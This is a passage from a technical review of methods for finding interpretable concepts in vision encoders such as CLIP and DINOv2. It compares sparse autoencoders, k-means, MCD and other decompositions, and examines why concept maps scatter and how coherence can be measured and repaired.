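The methods described so far represent a concept by a single vector. That may be too narrow for a concept such as "car", which covers both sports cars and ambulances. Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) instead represents each concept by a subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin). *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders* (Puścian, 2026) describes the steps.

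The first step, sparse subspace clustering, writes each patch feature as a combination of other patch features while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible. Features in the same subspace can usually be built from a few others in that subspace, so the large weights connect patches of the same concept. The method turns these weights into an affinity matrix and applies spectral clustering, the eigenvector technique that Sammani and Deligiannis adapted to find the main object. PCA within each cluster then gives perpendicular vectors U that span the concept's subspace. The strength of the concept in a feature h is ‖Uᵀh‖², the squared length of the part of h that lies in the subspace.

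In H ≈ ZD, each concept corresponds to a block of rows in D instead of a single row, and its coefficients may be positive or negative.

The strengths add up properly only if the subspaces are perpendicular, which MCD assumes. Suppose one concept is the line along (1, 0) and another is the line along (0.8, 0.6). A feature of (1, 0) then has a strength of 1 in the first concept and 0.64 in the second. These total 1.64, but the feature's squared length is only 1, so the concept maps would count part of the feature twice.

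Puścian tried MCD with six concepts on patch features from SigLIP. In one photograph, one concept covered a horse's face and another covered a person. In another photograph with animals, no concept specialised in any one animal. He lists noisy patch features among the current problems, and suspects that SigLIP captures the scene better than fine details of parts. MCD is also resource-intensive because it needs a weight for every pair of patches. Puścian used a sample of 5,000 patches, about as many as 26 photographs contain, which required 25 million weights.

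### Sparse autoencoders: a large dictionary, few entries at a time

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has far more concepts than the methods above but uses only a few of them for each patch. It computes the coefficients with a small network, z = ReLU(W(h − b)), and rebuilds the feature as ĥ = zD + b, where W, D and b are learned. In its basic form, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zₖ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large coefficients and pushes most of them to exactly zero. A larger λ gives fewer active concepts and a worse reconstruction. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

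ReLU keeps the coefficients non-negative, while D can contain any numbers. An SAE can therefore fit transformer features without the problem that affects NMF.

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the patch features and summary token from the second-to-last layer of CLIP ViT-B/16. The choice of layer matters for the effect claim because these features can still influence CLIP's answer through the last layer, unlike the final patch features. The dictionary has 49,152 entries, 64 for each of the 768 numbers in a feature. One entry responds to dogs' noses and another to the printed word "MILK". A large group of entries were rarely and weakly active, and the researchers could not interpret many of them.

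| Method | What a concept is | Coefficients (Z) | Dictionary (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, ACE | A group of similar features | One 1 per row, the rest 0 | Centroids |
| PCA | A direction of variation | Any values | Perpendicular rows |
| ICE, CRAFT (NMF) | A part that adds to other parts | No negative values | No negative values |
| MCD | A subspace | Any values, in blocks | A block of rows per concept |
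| SAE | A direction that few patches use | Few non-zero values, none negative | Any values |

Like k-means, the other decompositions ignore where a patch lies in the image. A more flexible decomposition can therefore describe the cheek patch better and still produce concepts that are scattered across the image. ACE avoids this only because it divides the image into regions before clustering.

### How the methods compare

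Fel and colleagues compared PCA, k-means and NMF on the penultimate layer of three convolutional networks, with 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Method | Relative error | Share of zero coefficients | Change between data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Relative error is the size of the error divided by the size of the feature. For the last column, Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of the images, paired each concept with its closest match in the other subset, and measured the distance between the two. K-means has the largest error, but its concepts change least between subsets. NMF is nearly as accurate as PCA and its concepts are much more stable, so Fel and colleagues recommend it as the best compromise. Their recommendation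 is based on networks with non-negative features, so it needs further tests before it can be applied to CLIP or DINO.

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) compares an SAE with bisecting k-means, which starts with one cluster and repeatedly splits clusters in two. The paper applies both methods to features from individual locations in ResNet-50 and gives each method eight times as many concepts as a feature has dimensions. Bisecting k-means had the lower relative error in six of the eight layers tested. In the earliest layer, the error was 0.37 for bisecting k-means and 1.90 for the SAE. In the last layer, it was 0.51 for bisecting k-means and 0.48 for the SAE.

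In the six layers where k-means beat the SAE, the SAE's relative error was between 1.25 and 1.90, which is worse than the error of exactly 1 from an all-zero reconstruction. This suggests that those SAEs were badly trained or tuned, so the result is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

After finding the centroids with k-means, Kim and colleagues rebuilt each feature as a sparse combination of them, rather than assigning it to a single cluster as k-means usually does. In the last layer, about 0.6% of the coefficients were non-zero. Features there have 2,048 numbers, and therefore 16,384 centroids, so each location used roughly 100 centroids. The experiment shows that centroids can make a good dictionary, but not that assigning each patch to one cluster describes its feature well.

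*stefanhex s shortform* reports an informal weekend experiment comparing plain k-means clustering with SAEs. K-means explained 72–87% of the variance in a network's activations, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. The post describes this as evidence neither for nor against SAEs. But since a method that doesn't assume features are sums of concepts can do about as well, an SAE's low reconstruction error alone is weak evidence that features are really sums of sparse concepts.

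#### Letting the data leave patches out

Density-based clustering does not require every patch to belong to a cluster. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) first compresses the features with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together. It then applies HDBSCAN, which identifies crowded regions separated by emptier ones. HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters and marks points in empty regions as noise, so it could leave the cheek patch unassigned.

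They compared methods by checking whether the concepts found in one layer of a transformer agreed best with those in a neighbouring layer, as one would expect if features change gradually. These are the shares of layers that passed, for patch features:

| Method | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| MCD | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| K-means | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Density-based | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The gap between k-means and density-based clustering is a single layer in each column, and each model has only about eleven layers to count. Vielhaben and colleagues also helped k-means by giving it the number of clusters that HDBSCAN had found, since there was no direct way to estimate one.

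HDBSCAN can also leave out too many patches. In this experiment it classified a rather high share of the features as noise, perhaps because the sample was too sparse in places. The experiment also averaged blocks of 4 × 4 patches, which is too coarse to separate a spaniel's ear from its muzzle. Density-based clustering is promising for the unit claim because it looks for actual gaps between groups, but this experiment doesn't establish that it finds better object parts.

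### Agreement between training runs

If a concept reflects how the encoder organises its features, a second run of the same method should find it again. SAEs often fail this test. Rocchi and colleagues note that small changes in settings or starting values can produce very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction errors.

In *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026), Choi, Lim and colleagues measured how much each method's dictionary changes between training runs on CLIP, DINOv2 and two language models. They trained each method three times with different random seeds and matched the dictionary entries of different runs one to one. They then calculated the average cosine similarity between matched entries and the average correlation between their coefficients, which shows whether matched entries respond to the same inputs.

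The paper's own method, ConSDL, scored 0.84 on the first measure and 0.78 on the second, while the six types of SAE in the comparison averaged about 0.71 and 0.57. Instead of using an SAE's encoder, ConSDL finds each feature's coefficients by solving a small optimisation problem, which takes more computing time. On CLIP, with a dictionary of 12,288 entries, about 9,000 ConSDL entries had a similarity above 0.7 across seeds, compared with about 4,000 for a standard SAE. By that threshold, roughly two-thirds of the standard SAE's entries would be unsafe to present as units of the image encoder after a single training run.

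Agreement between runs is still indirect evidence. Choi and colleagues tested it on artificial data with a known dictionary. Methods that agreed more across seeds also recovered the true dictionary entries and coefficients better, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.99 respectively. But near-duplicate entries can inflate agreement, because they make a match easier to find. A version of ConSDL without the penalty on similar entries reached a higher dictionary similarity on CLIP than the full version, 0.85 against 0.78, although 5,564 of its 12,288 entries were near-duplicates.

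K-means can also produce stable clusters even when the features have no natural boundaries. Suppose the features of ear and neck patches are spread evenly along a line, with no gap. K-means with two clusters will cut the line near the middle every time. Failing a seed test is therefore a good reason to discard a concept, but a concept that passes may still lack natural boundaries.

Tying concepts to real data can make them more stable. Archetypal SAEs do this by requiring every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of actual features. K-means centroids are already averages of features, which is one reason Kim and colleagues prefer them for their purpose.

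### How many concepts

The number of concepts determines how detailed the explanation is. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a ConSDL dictionary for CLIP with 3,072 entries had one for golden retrievers, while a dictionary with 12,288 entries had six related ones, covering features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. The smaller dictionary is useful for explaining why CLIP distinguishes a retriever from a cat, and the larger one for explaining which part of the dog mattered.

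Some methods don't always produce finer concepts when the dictionary is larger. Two SAE types kept almost the same broad retriever entry in the larger dictionary, with similarities of 0.99 and 0.98 to the original.

Reconstruction error can't settle the number by itself, because the best achievable error never rises when concepts are added. The six ear and muzzle patches show this:

| Number of clusters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
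|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error J | 2.00 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With six clusters, every patch is its own concept and the error is zero, but this explains nothing. A common rule is to stop adding clusters where the error curve bends, which here is clearly at two. The curve for real features may not have such a bend. In stefanhex's experiment, the results for clustering and SAEs formed a fairly straight line on a logarithmic plot, so there was no obvious place to stop.

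However, concepts tend to be more stable across runs when there are fewer of them. K-means with one cluster returns the average of all the features whatever the seed, but with more clusters, different runs can disagree more. Choi and colleagues grouped the entries of their CLIP dictionaries, which held between 3,072 and 12,288 entries, into clusters and compared the clusters across training runs. They scaled the score so that 1 means the same agreement as rerunning k-means on a single dictionary. On average, ConSDL scored 1 with 192 entries per cluster and 0.88 with three.

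Rocchi and colleagues use human labels as a further guide. They trained concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict labelled attributes and then use them to choose a class, and tested how well SAEs recovered the attributes' directions. With more dictionary entries, the SAE covered more of the attributes, but individual entries matched them less closely. The best balance came with about two entries for each number in a feature, far fewer than the 64 that Lim and colleagues used.

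A large dictionary can easily appear successful. In one of their checks, on a vision transformer with ImageNet, a randomly initialised SAE covered 91% of the attribute directions, measured by squared length, while a trained one covered 1%. Yet the trained SAE explained 76% of the variance in the attributes' actual values, compared with 20% for the random one. Almost any concept can be built from enough random vectors, so coverage is a poor basis for choosing a dictionary size. The size that scores best also depends on which attributes people chose to label.

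The last limit on the number of concepts is how many a reader can hold in mind at once, which psychologists estimate at about four to seven. Sammani and Deligiannis's five clusters per class fall within this range, but 100 active SAE entries exceed it. The dictionary can still be larger than the explanation if a separate step selects which concepts to show. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the five most important ACE concepts were enough to recover roughly 80% of the network's original accuracy. That result concerns whole classes in one convolutional network, but it suggests that a short list can sometimes contain most of the relevant information.

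A sensible procedure is to pick a number of concepts that gives the level of detail the question requires, then try several numbers around it with at least three seeds each. One can then keep the largest number at which most concepts recur across seeds, drop the concepts that don't, and show only a handful of the rest. For Sammani and Deligiannis's pipeline, this would mean testing for each class whether five clusters are more reproducible than, say, four or eight, since images of a dog's head and a fire engine may not have the same number of parts.

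### Whether decomposition is necessary

All these methods assume that the network's own units are unsuitable as concepts, usually because single neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept across many neurons. Separating the concepts would then require a second model, such as an SAE.

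In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this reading of the evidence, some of which he had helped produce, was mistaken. He retrained InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, with a few standard improvements to its architecture, and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Neurons in smaller versions were broader, such as one for many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job.

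If he is right, the case for neurons is strong. They are part of the network, so the unit claim needs almost no further evidence. Once the encoder is trained, there is also no number of clusters to choose and no seed to vary. Work on language models gives him some support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that neurons give descriptions as sparse as SAEs do, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar test. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

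However, an explanation made of neurons can be long even if each neuron is readable on its own. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a direct reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

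The argument is also about neurons, whereas k-means clusters patch features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, defines neurons as the hidden units of the small network within each layer that processes each vector separately. A patch feature is the running total to which all the layers have added their outputs, so its 768 numbers are not neurons in this sense. Even if every neuron in CLIP were interpretable, the patch features would still need some decomposition before anyone could interpret them.

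One could skip the patch features and shade the patches where a neuron is active. ViT-Base has 36,864 of these neurons (3,072 in each of twelve layers), close to the size of Lim and colleagues' dictionary, so someone would still have to choose which few to show.

Rejecting superposition also doesn't guarantee readable neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network with no more concepts than neurons can still store each concept along a direction that combines several neurons. For example, two concepts along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular and easy to separate, but each involves both neurons. Cammarata can answer this only with empirical evidence, and his evidence on images comes from a convolutional network that he modified. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what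 counts as one job.

For CLIP and DINO, the objection is a good reason to include single neurons as a baseline whenever someone claims that an SAE or a set of clusters is easier to interpret, but not yet a reason to abandon decomposition. Using neurons would not solve the problem of scattered regions either. Attention can bring information from anywhere in the picture to any patch, so a neuron that clearly represents one thing may still be active in patches far from that thing.

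## Telling coherent clusters from scattered ones, and why clusters scatter

In a coherent concept map of the spaniel, one colour fills the ears, while in a scattered one the same colour appears on part of an ear, a paw and two spots of the fence behind the dog. Sammani and Deligiannis list scattered maps among the limitations of their method. Some of the concepts they found in CLIP, whether with k-means or PCA, were noisy and scattered, and the phrases attached to them were inaccurate.

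They tried two other clustering algorithms, but neither helped. DBSCAN builds clusters from points that have many close neighbours in feature space, and hierarchical clustering merges the most similar groups step by step. They noticed the problem was less severe in DINO.

This evidence is thin because it consists of four pictured examples, with no count of how often scatter occurs. Five clusters per class and 50,000 validation images give up to 250,000 concept maps, one for each cluster in each image. The four examples show that scatter happens, but it could affect one map in a thousand or one in three. No pictures or numbers support the remark about DINO.

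### A disagreement about CLIP

A year later, *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) described CLIP's clusters in nearly opposite terms, as "semantically coherent". Its method runs k-means on the patch features of ViT-B/16, an encoder that Sammani and Deligiannis also used, then hides one cluster at a time from CLIP and measures how the output changes. The paper also describes the resulting heatmaps as coherent and aligned with objects. It too relies on pictures and gives no coherence score.

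The two papers cluster different things, so both could be right:

| | Sammani and Deligiannis | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images in each run of k-means | 50 of one class | 1 |
| Patches | Only those on the main object | All |
| Number of clusters | 5 | 7 |
| Pictures of clusters | Four failures | Typical results |

Pooling images can by itself scatter a cluster. Suppose each feature is a single number, and across the 50 photographs dark coats have features near 0 and pale coats near 1. K-means with two clusters then puts its boundary at about 0.5. Six patches in a row along a brown spaniel's flank have features 0.47, 0.52, 0.49, 0.53, 0.48 and 0.51. These values are almost identical, but the patches alternate between the two clusters, so the flank looks striped on the map. If k-means ran on this photograph alone, with the lawn's features near 3, it would put all six patches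 in one cluster and the lawn in the other.

The background also affects how coherent the clusters look. Lawns and skies cover large areas with similar features, so they easily form solid regions and make the whole map look tidy. Agarwal and colleagues include them, while Sammani and Deligiannis remove most of the background before clustering, so all five of their clusters have to divide the object, where the differences between patches are finer.

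A tidy heatmap also doesn't guarantee that every cluster is coherent. Agarwal and colleagues weight each cluster by its effect on CLIP's answer before adding the clusters up, so a scattered cluster with little effect would be nearly invisible in the heatmap.

Part of the disagreement may be over the term "semantically coherent", which means that the patches in a cluster resemble each other in content, whether or not they are next to each other. A cluster of car wheels is semantically coherent even though the wheels are apart. Settling the rest would require clustering the same CLIP features both ways and scoring the maps.

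### Measuring coherence

A simple measure of coherence is the share of a cluster's patches that lie in its largest connected region, where two patches are connected if they share a side. A cluster of eight patches scores 1.0 if they form one region, and 0.5 if they form regions of 4, 2, 1 and 1.

The share alone loses information, since two blocks of four also score 0.5. It helps to count the pieces as well, and to count how many pairs of patches within the cluster share a side:

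| Layout of eight patches | Share in largest region | Pieces | Adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 2 × 4 block | 1.0 | 1 | 10 |
| Two 2 × 2 blocks | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| A 2 × 2 block, a pair and two single patches | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Eight single patches | 0.125 | 8 | 0 |

Eight patches placed at random on a 14 × 14 grid would have about 0.5 adjacent pairs on average. The third layout has ten times as many, so it is far from random even though it looks untidy.

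These numbers depend on which patches count as connected and on the size of the patch grid. A dog's leash that crosses four patches diagonally counts as four pieces if connected patches must share a side, but as one if touching corners is enough. CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels has 576 patches, so an ear that covers ten patches in ViT-B/16 covers about 29 there and has more chances to break up, so comparisons between encoders are only fair on the same grid.

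A large cluster can also look coherent when it isn't. If a cluster covers most of the picture, its patches will be largely connected even if they are placed at random. On a large grid, this starts to happen at about 59% coverage.

A shuffled control deals with this problem. It compares how often neighbouring patches belong to the same cluster before and after shuffling the cluster numbers over the grid. In a map with 20 ear patches and 176 others, about 81.6% of neighbouring pairs still match after shuffling, because most patches are in the larger group. If 90% of the pairs match in the real map, the result is only (0.900 − 0.816) / (1 − 0.816) = 0.46 of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

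Many methods give each patch a strength for each concept instead of a cluster number. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, measure how quickly such a map changes from patch to patch. Leaving out a constant, their score for a map with strengths xᵢ and average strength x̄ is

Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where the upper sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches and the lower one over all patches. The upper sum is the same quantity, xᵀLx, that spectral clustering uses to find a good split. A smooth map scores low and a speckled one high.

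#### Region Coherence

The scores so far need no labels. Mencattini and colleagues also define Region Coherence, which compares a set of concepts with outlines that people have drawn. They take photographs in which annotators have labelled every pixel, leave out the patches on boundaries, and compute how similar the concept strengths are for each pair of remaining patches. Then they calculate

Region Coherence = 100 × average over distances d of [s_within(d) − s_between(d)].

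Here s_within(d) is the average similarity of two patches d apart in the same region, and s_between(d) is the average for two patches d apart in different regions. If two lawn patches three squares apart have a similarity of 0.5, and a lawn patch and a dog patch three squares apart have 0.3, that distance contributes 20 points. Matching the distances is necessary because patches in the same region are usually closer together, and closer patches tend to be more similar whatever they depict. A standard TopK SAE on DINOv2 scored 15.5.

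Region Coherence suits whole objects better than parts. If annotators outlined a whole dog, a method that correctly separates its ears from its muzzle gets a lower score because it lowers the similarity within the dog.

No coherence score can be the only goal, because meaningless clusters can easily score well. For example, cutting every photograph into five horizontal bands gives five perfectly connected clusters. Mencattini and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. When they increased an already strong penalty on differences between neighbouring patches tenfold, Region Coherence rose by a median of 16 points, but the match between individual concepts and annotated objects fell by 43 points.

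### Objectives that ignore position

Clusters can scatter in the first place because the usual methods have no reason to avoid it. Mencattini and colleagues prove this for SAEs that treat each patch separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which puts the rows of another matrix in a new order. The features H and the coefficients Z have one row per patch, so PH and PZ describe the same patches after a shuffle. The reconstruction error of the shuffled picture is

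‖PH − PZD‖² = ‖P(H − ZD)‖² = ‖H − ZD‖².

The sparsity penalty is a sum with one term per patch, so the order of the patches doesn't affect it. The objective is therefore the same for the real picture and any scrambled version of it.

The proof also applies to k-means, the special case of H ≈ ZD where each row of Z contains a single 1. The penalty then has no effect, and the error is the quantity J from before. If we shuffle the 196 features of the spaniel photograph and start from the same centroids, k-means finds the same clusters.

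(The shuffle has to come after the encoder. Shuffling the squares of the photograph itself would change the features, because the encoder adds position vectors and lets patches exchange information.)

This probably explains why DBSCAN and hierarchical clustering made no difference. They draw boundaries in feature space differently, but in their standard form both also use only the distances between features, not the patches' positions in the image.

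Mencattini and colleagues also interpret the result probabilistically. Training an SAE amounts to looking for the most probable coefficients, given an assumption about which coefficients are likely before seeing the features. The penalty is a sum of separate terms for each patch, so it assumes that patches are independent. Under this assumption, knowing that one patch contains grass makes grass no more likely in the patch next to it, which is plainly wrong for photographs.

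K-means ignores the position of patches, but that alone doesn't scatter clusters. If neighbouring patches have similar features, k-means will still group them together. All the coherence in a cluster has to come from the features, so the next step is to check how much spatial order they contain.

### How much neighbours have in common

Mencattini and colleagues found that in DINOv2, a patch's neighbours in the grid explain more of the variation in its feature than an equal number of patches picked at random from the same image. The random patches control for whatever the whole photograph has in common, such as its lighting or setting. Nearby patches were also more similar than distant ones from the first layer to the last.

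DINOv2's features therefore contain spatial order that a clustering method can pick up even if it isn't designed to. This is consistent with the remark that DINO's clusters scatter less than CLIP's, but doesn't confirm it, because the experiment did not include CLIP.

Some of the similarity may have little to do with content. When Mencattini and colleagues averaged the features at each position over many images, a plot of the averages still resembled the grid. This could be because of how photographers frame their pictures, with skies usually at the top, or because the features retain traces of the position vectors that the encoder adds at the start. If position vectors are the cause, a cluster could form a neat region merely because its patches are all in the upper left corner. Looking up the cluster in other photographs would reveal this, because it would stay in that corner regardless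 of what was there.

Even with these features, standard SAEs produced broken maps. The map for an entry that should cover an object had holes, and neighbouring patches of the same surface activated different entries. The coefficients of every standard SAE in the study varied too quickly from patch to patch to match the annotators' outlines.

One reason clusters scatter is that SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction, and pieces of a concept may reconstruct features better than the whole concept does. In one experiment, raising the number of entries a basic SAE could use per patch from 8 to 256 increased the share of feature variance it explained from 41% to 85%. But the match between the best entry for each object class and the annotated objects fell from 52% to 28% of what a classifier trained on the same features achieved. The scoring may exaggerate this fall because it counts any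 non-zero coefficient as active, which gives SAEs with more active entries larger and looser maps. Still, judged by reconstruction error alone, the concepts would have seemed to improve.

The training of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 includes objectives aimed directly at patch features, so their clusters should scatter less than CLIP's. The shuffled control can test this prediction without annotations.

### CLIP's last block

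CLIP's patch features are less spatially ordered, and several researchers attribute much of this problem to its last layer. According to *LoCo* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), attention in the last block mixes information from different regions. The block's feed-forward network and residual connection then spread information about the whole image further into the patch features.

Whether mixing patch features harms clustering depends on how they are mixed. For example, an ear patch might have the feature (0.9, 0.1) and a lawn patch (0.1, 0.9). If the last block replaces half of each feature with the image average of (0.5, 0.5), they become (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), and the squared distance between them drops from 1.28 to 0.32. K-means can still separate them, but the same amount of noise is now more likely to put a patch in the wrong cluster.

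Uneven mixing does more damage. Suppose one patch in the middle of the ear ends up with 20% of its own feature and 80% of the lawn's. Its feature is then (0.26, 0.74), so k-means assigns it to the lawn cluster. The map now has a hole in the ear, and the lawn cluster has a stray patch on the dog's head.

Fairly direct evidence supports this cause. Li and colleagues report that changing how CLIP's last block computes attention, without retraining the model, makes the patch features more consistent across space. If the earlier layers had already destroyed the spatial order, changing the last one could not restore it.

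The last layer's keys are computed before the mixing, so if the last block causes the scatter, clusters of keys should scatter less than clusters of tokens. The box-drawing results from Sammani and Deligiannis give this mixed support, because keys did better than tokens only in the larger encoder. But a box around the main object is a crude measure of scatter, and the shares and pair counts above would make the comparison more informative.

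Li and colleagues instead measure spatial consistency by matching each patch to category names and checking how well the resulting areas fit the true outlines of objects. They argue that this is a suitable proxy, and they found that encoders that scored better on it also recognised more of the objects in a picture. However, a patch can get the wrong name either because its feature is inconsistent with its neighbours' or because CLIP matches single patches with words poorly, and the measure doesn't distinguish between these causes. If the last block added the same vector to every patch, the matches with words would change, but the distances between patches and the k-means clusters would not. Noisy text maps are therefore compatible with the tidy clusters that Agarwal and colleagues describe.

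#### What caption training rewards

The deeper cause is that CLIP is not trained to produce good patch features. Li and colleagues point out that its training objective compares images with texts and has no term for spatial consistency.

The last layer's patch features can't influence CLIP's output. The last block applies the same matrices to the summary token and to the patches, but training adjusts the query matrix and the small network only according to their effect on the summary token. So if the last block made the patch features useless, training would not correct it.

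The earlier layers are different, because their patch features still reach the summary token through attention. Even there, training rewards the network for giving the summary token useful information, whichever patch it comes from. If the image is easy to match to the word "spaniel", training doesn't reward the network for storing the ear's texture in the patch that shows the ear.

DINOv2's loss on hidden patches penalises a feature that ends up in the wrong place. SigLIP's pooling gives the final patch features a training signal but doesn't reward them for being in the right place. Agarwal and colleagues also show coherent heatmaps for a SigLIP encoder, although again only in pictures.

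### Outlier patches and registers

Some patch features hold information unrelated to their patch's location. In many vision transformers, a few patches have feature vectors far longer than the others in the same layer, with no visible reason in the picture. Researchers call these outlier tokens. The usual explanation is that the network uses patches with little content of their own, such as a piece of blank wall, to store information about the whole image. The standard fix is to give the network a few extra vectors, called registers, that belong to no patch and can store this information instead.

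K-means is very sensitive to such patches. Suppose a photograph has 190 ordinary patches, each at a squared distance of about 1 from its centroid, and six outliers that resemble each other but lie at a squared distance of 100 from everything else. Adding the outliers to a cluster of 40 ordinary patches would raise J by more than 500, while the ordinary patches contribute only about 190 in total. K-means will therefore place one centroid on the outliers, producing a "concept" made of six isolated patches in different parts of the background.

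Boubekki and colleagues found this pattern when they clustered DINOv2's features within single images, using five clusters per image. In some images the artefacts formed their own cluster, and in others they joined a cluster that also covered something meaningful. The second outcome is harder to notice because most of the map looks right. Their method scales features to length 1 before clustering, so the artefacts must differ from ordinary patches in direction as well as length, and rescaling alone does not fix the problem.

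Registers didn't remove all the artefacts from the example pictures. To find out where the artefacts lie, Boubekki and colleagues measured how often a cluster matched the box around an object, in encoders with and without registers. In the small encoder, registers changed this score by less than one percentage point on each of three datasets. The researchers conclude that the artefacts mostly affect the background, since removing them hardly improves the match with objects.

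The conclusion is plausible, but the test scores only the cluster that fits the object best, so stray patches elsewhere hardly affect the score. In the larger encoder, ViT-B/14, registers raised the score by 1.4 to 2.8 points on all three datasets, which suggests that outliers may sometimes interfere with objects too.

Outliers can't fully explain scatter. Mencattini and colleagues used a DINOv2 encoder with four registers, and standard SAEs still produced maps with holes. For CLIP, Li and colleagues used a corrected encoder that has a separate step for repairing anomalous tokens. They switched this step off to save time, and describe its benefit as sharper boundaries. This hints that mixing in the last block is a bigger problem in CLIP than anomalous tokens, although they don't report a comparison that separates the two effects.

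### When scatter is correct

Some concepts appear in several parts of an image. A lorry has wheels at both ends, a brick pattern may appear on two walls, and a red collar may match a red ball on the other side of the lawn. If the encoder represents the matching regions in the same way, a correct concept map has separate pieces, and a low connectedness score is not a flaw.

Using the measures together can often reveal the difference. Suppose a lorry has four visible wheels, each covering a 2 × 2 block of patches. The largest region contains only a quarter of the 16 patches, a worse share than in the untidy example with eight patches. But the cluster has 16 adjacent pairs, while 16 randomly placed patches would have only about 2.3. A wheel cluster consists of a few solid pieces of similar size, whereas noise tends to produce many single patches.

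The size of the pieces can't distinguish a cluster of objects from a cluster of outliers when the objects are tiny. Distant birds in a flock may each fill one patch, so their map will have the same statistics as a map of outliers. Shifting the photograph by a few patches and clustering again can help tell them apart. Pieces that belong to birds should move with the birds, while outliers are more likely to appear in new places because they depend less on local content. Enlarging the pieces to compare them and looking at the same cluster in other photographs also help.

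A cluster can be consistent even when its pieces don't look alike. Boubekki and colleagues found a bird cluster in a convolutional network, and it covered heads, eyes, tails and watermarks. They take this as a sign that the network represents these different parts as one high-level concept related to birds. They may be right, in which case the cluster is a single concept that is hard to describe, because no short phrase covers a beak, a tail and a watermark. But the watermarks could also mean that the cluster groups small areas of strong contrast, which birds happen to have on their heads and tails. We can't tell which explanation is right from the map alone.

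Requiring connected regions would avoid these puzzles but break up real concepts. Boubekki and colleagues ran the Segment Anything Model, a widely used tool that divides a picture into objects and surfaces, on the same bird pictures. It outlined most of the birds well but put an owl's two eyes into different segments.

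## Making concepts more coherent, and what each repair costs

Researchers have tried to make scattered concepts more coherent by changing the finished map, the encoder, the way the image is divided into regions, or the objective that finds the concepts. Any of these changes may remove noise that hid a real region in the encoder's features. It may also produce a neat region that the features don't contain, and the two results can look identical.

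The shuffled control from the previous section helps show whether a repair created the connected regions in a map. It computes the patch features of a photograph, moves them to random positions on the grid, and then applies the repair. The shuffled features have no spatial order, so if the repaired map still has large connected regions, the repair created them.

### Repairing the finished map

Sammani and Deligiannis clean up their foreground map, which separates the main object from the background, in two steps. They first keep only its largest connected region. A conditional random field (CRF) then turns the blocky patches into a pixel-level outline. It labels each pixel as inside or outside by minimising a total penalty, which rises when a pixel's label disagrees with the patch map and when two pixels that are close together and similar in colour have different labels. The outline therefore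 moves towards nearby colour edges, such as the line where a brown ear meets a green lawn.

To check that these steps don't distort the map, Sammani and Deligiannis repeated their ImageNet test with everything outside the map blurred. ViT-B/16's accuracy was 64.40% with the original map, 64.30% with only the largest region kept, and 64.32% with the CRF added as well. Across five CLIP encoders, the two steps together never changed accuracy by more than 0.13 points. Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that the steps preserve the map's faithfulness.

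That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A change of 0.1 points is a net change of 50 images out of 50,000, so the filter could have spoiled 500 answers and corrected 450 others. The mild blur may also leave the dropped pieces recognisable. Most importantly, the check tests the foreground map, not individual concepts such as the ears or the muzzle.

Sammani and Deligiannis also filter individual concepts. When a concept is scattered, they pass only its largest region to the naming step. They report that this helps with inaccurate phrases, although the map the user sees is still scattered.

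Suppose a cluster has four patches on the spaniel's ear, two on a paw and two single patches on the fence. The filter keeps only the largest region, the ear, and "long feathered ears" fits what is left in this photograph. But the concept is no more coherent, because the cluster still contains the paw and the fence, and in the next photograph the largest region may be a piece of fence.

The filter also fails the shuffled control by construction, because it raises the share of patches in the largest region to 1.0 for every cluster, including one made of random patches. It damages concepts that correctly consist of several pieces. For example, it keeps only one of a lorry's four wheels, and the choice is arbitrary if they are equally large. Anyone who uses the filter should therefore compute the coherence scores before applying it and show the original map next to the filtered one.

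The CRF has a similar weakness. Its outline follows the colours of the photograph, so a crisp edge around the ear is not evidence about the encoder.

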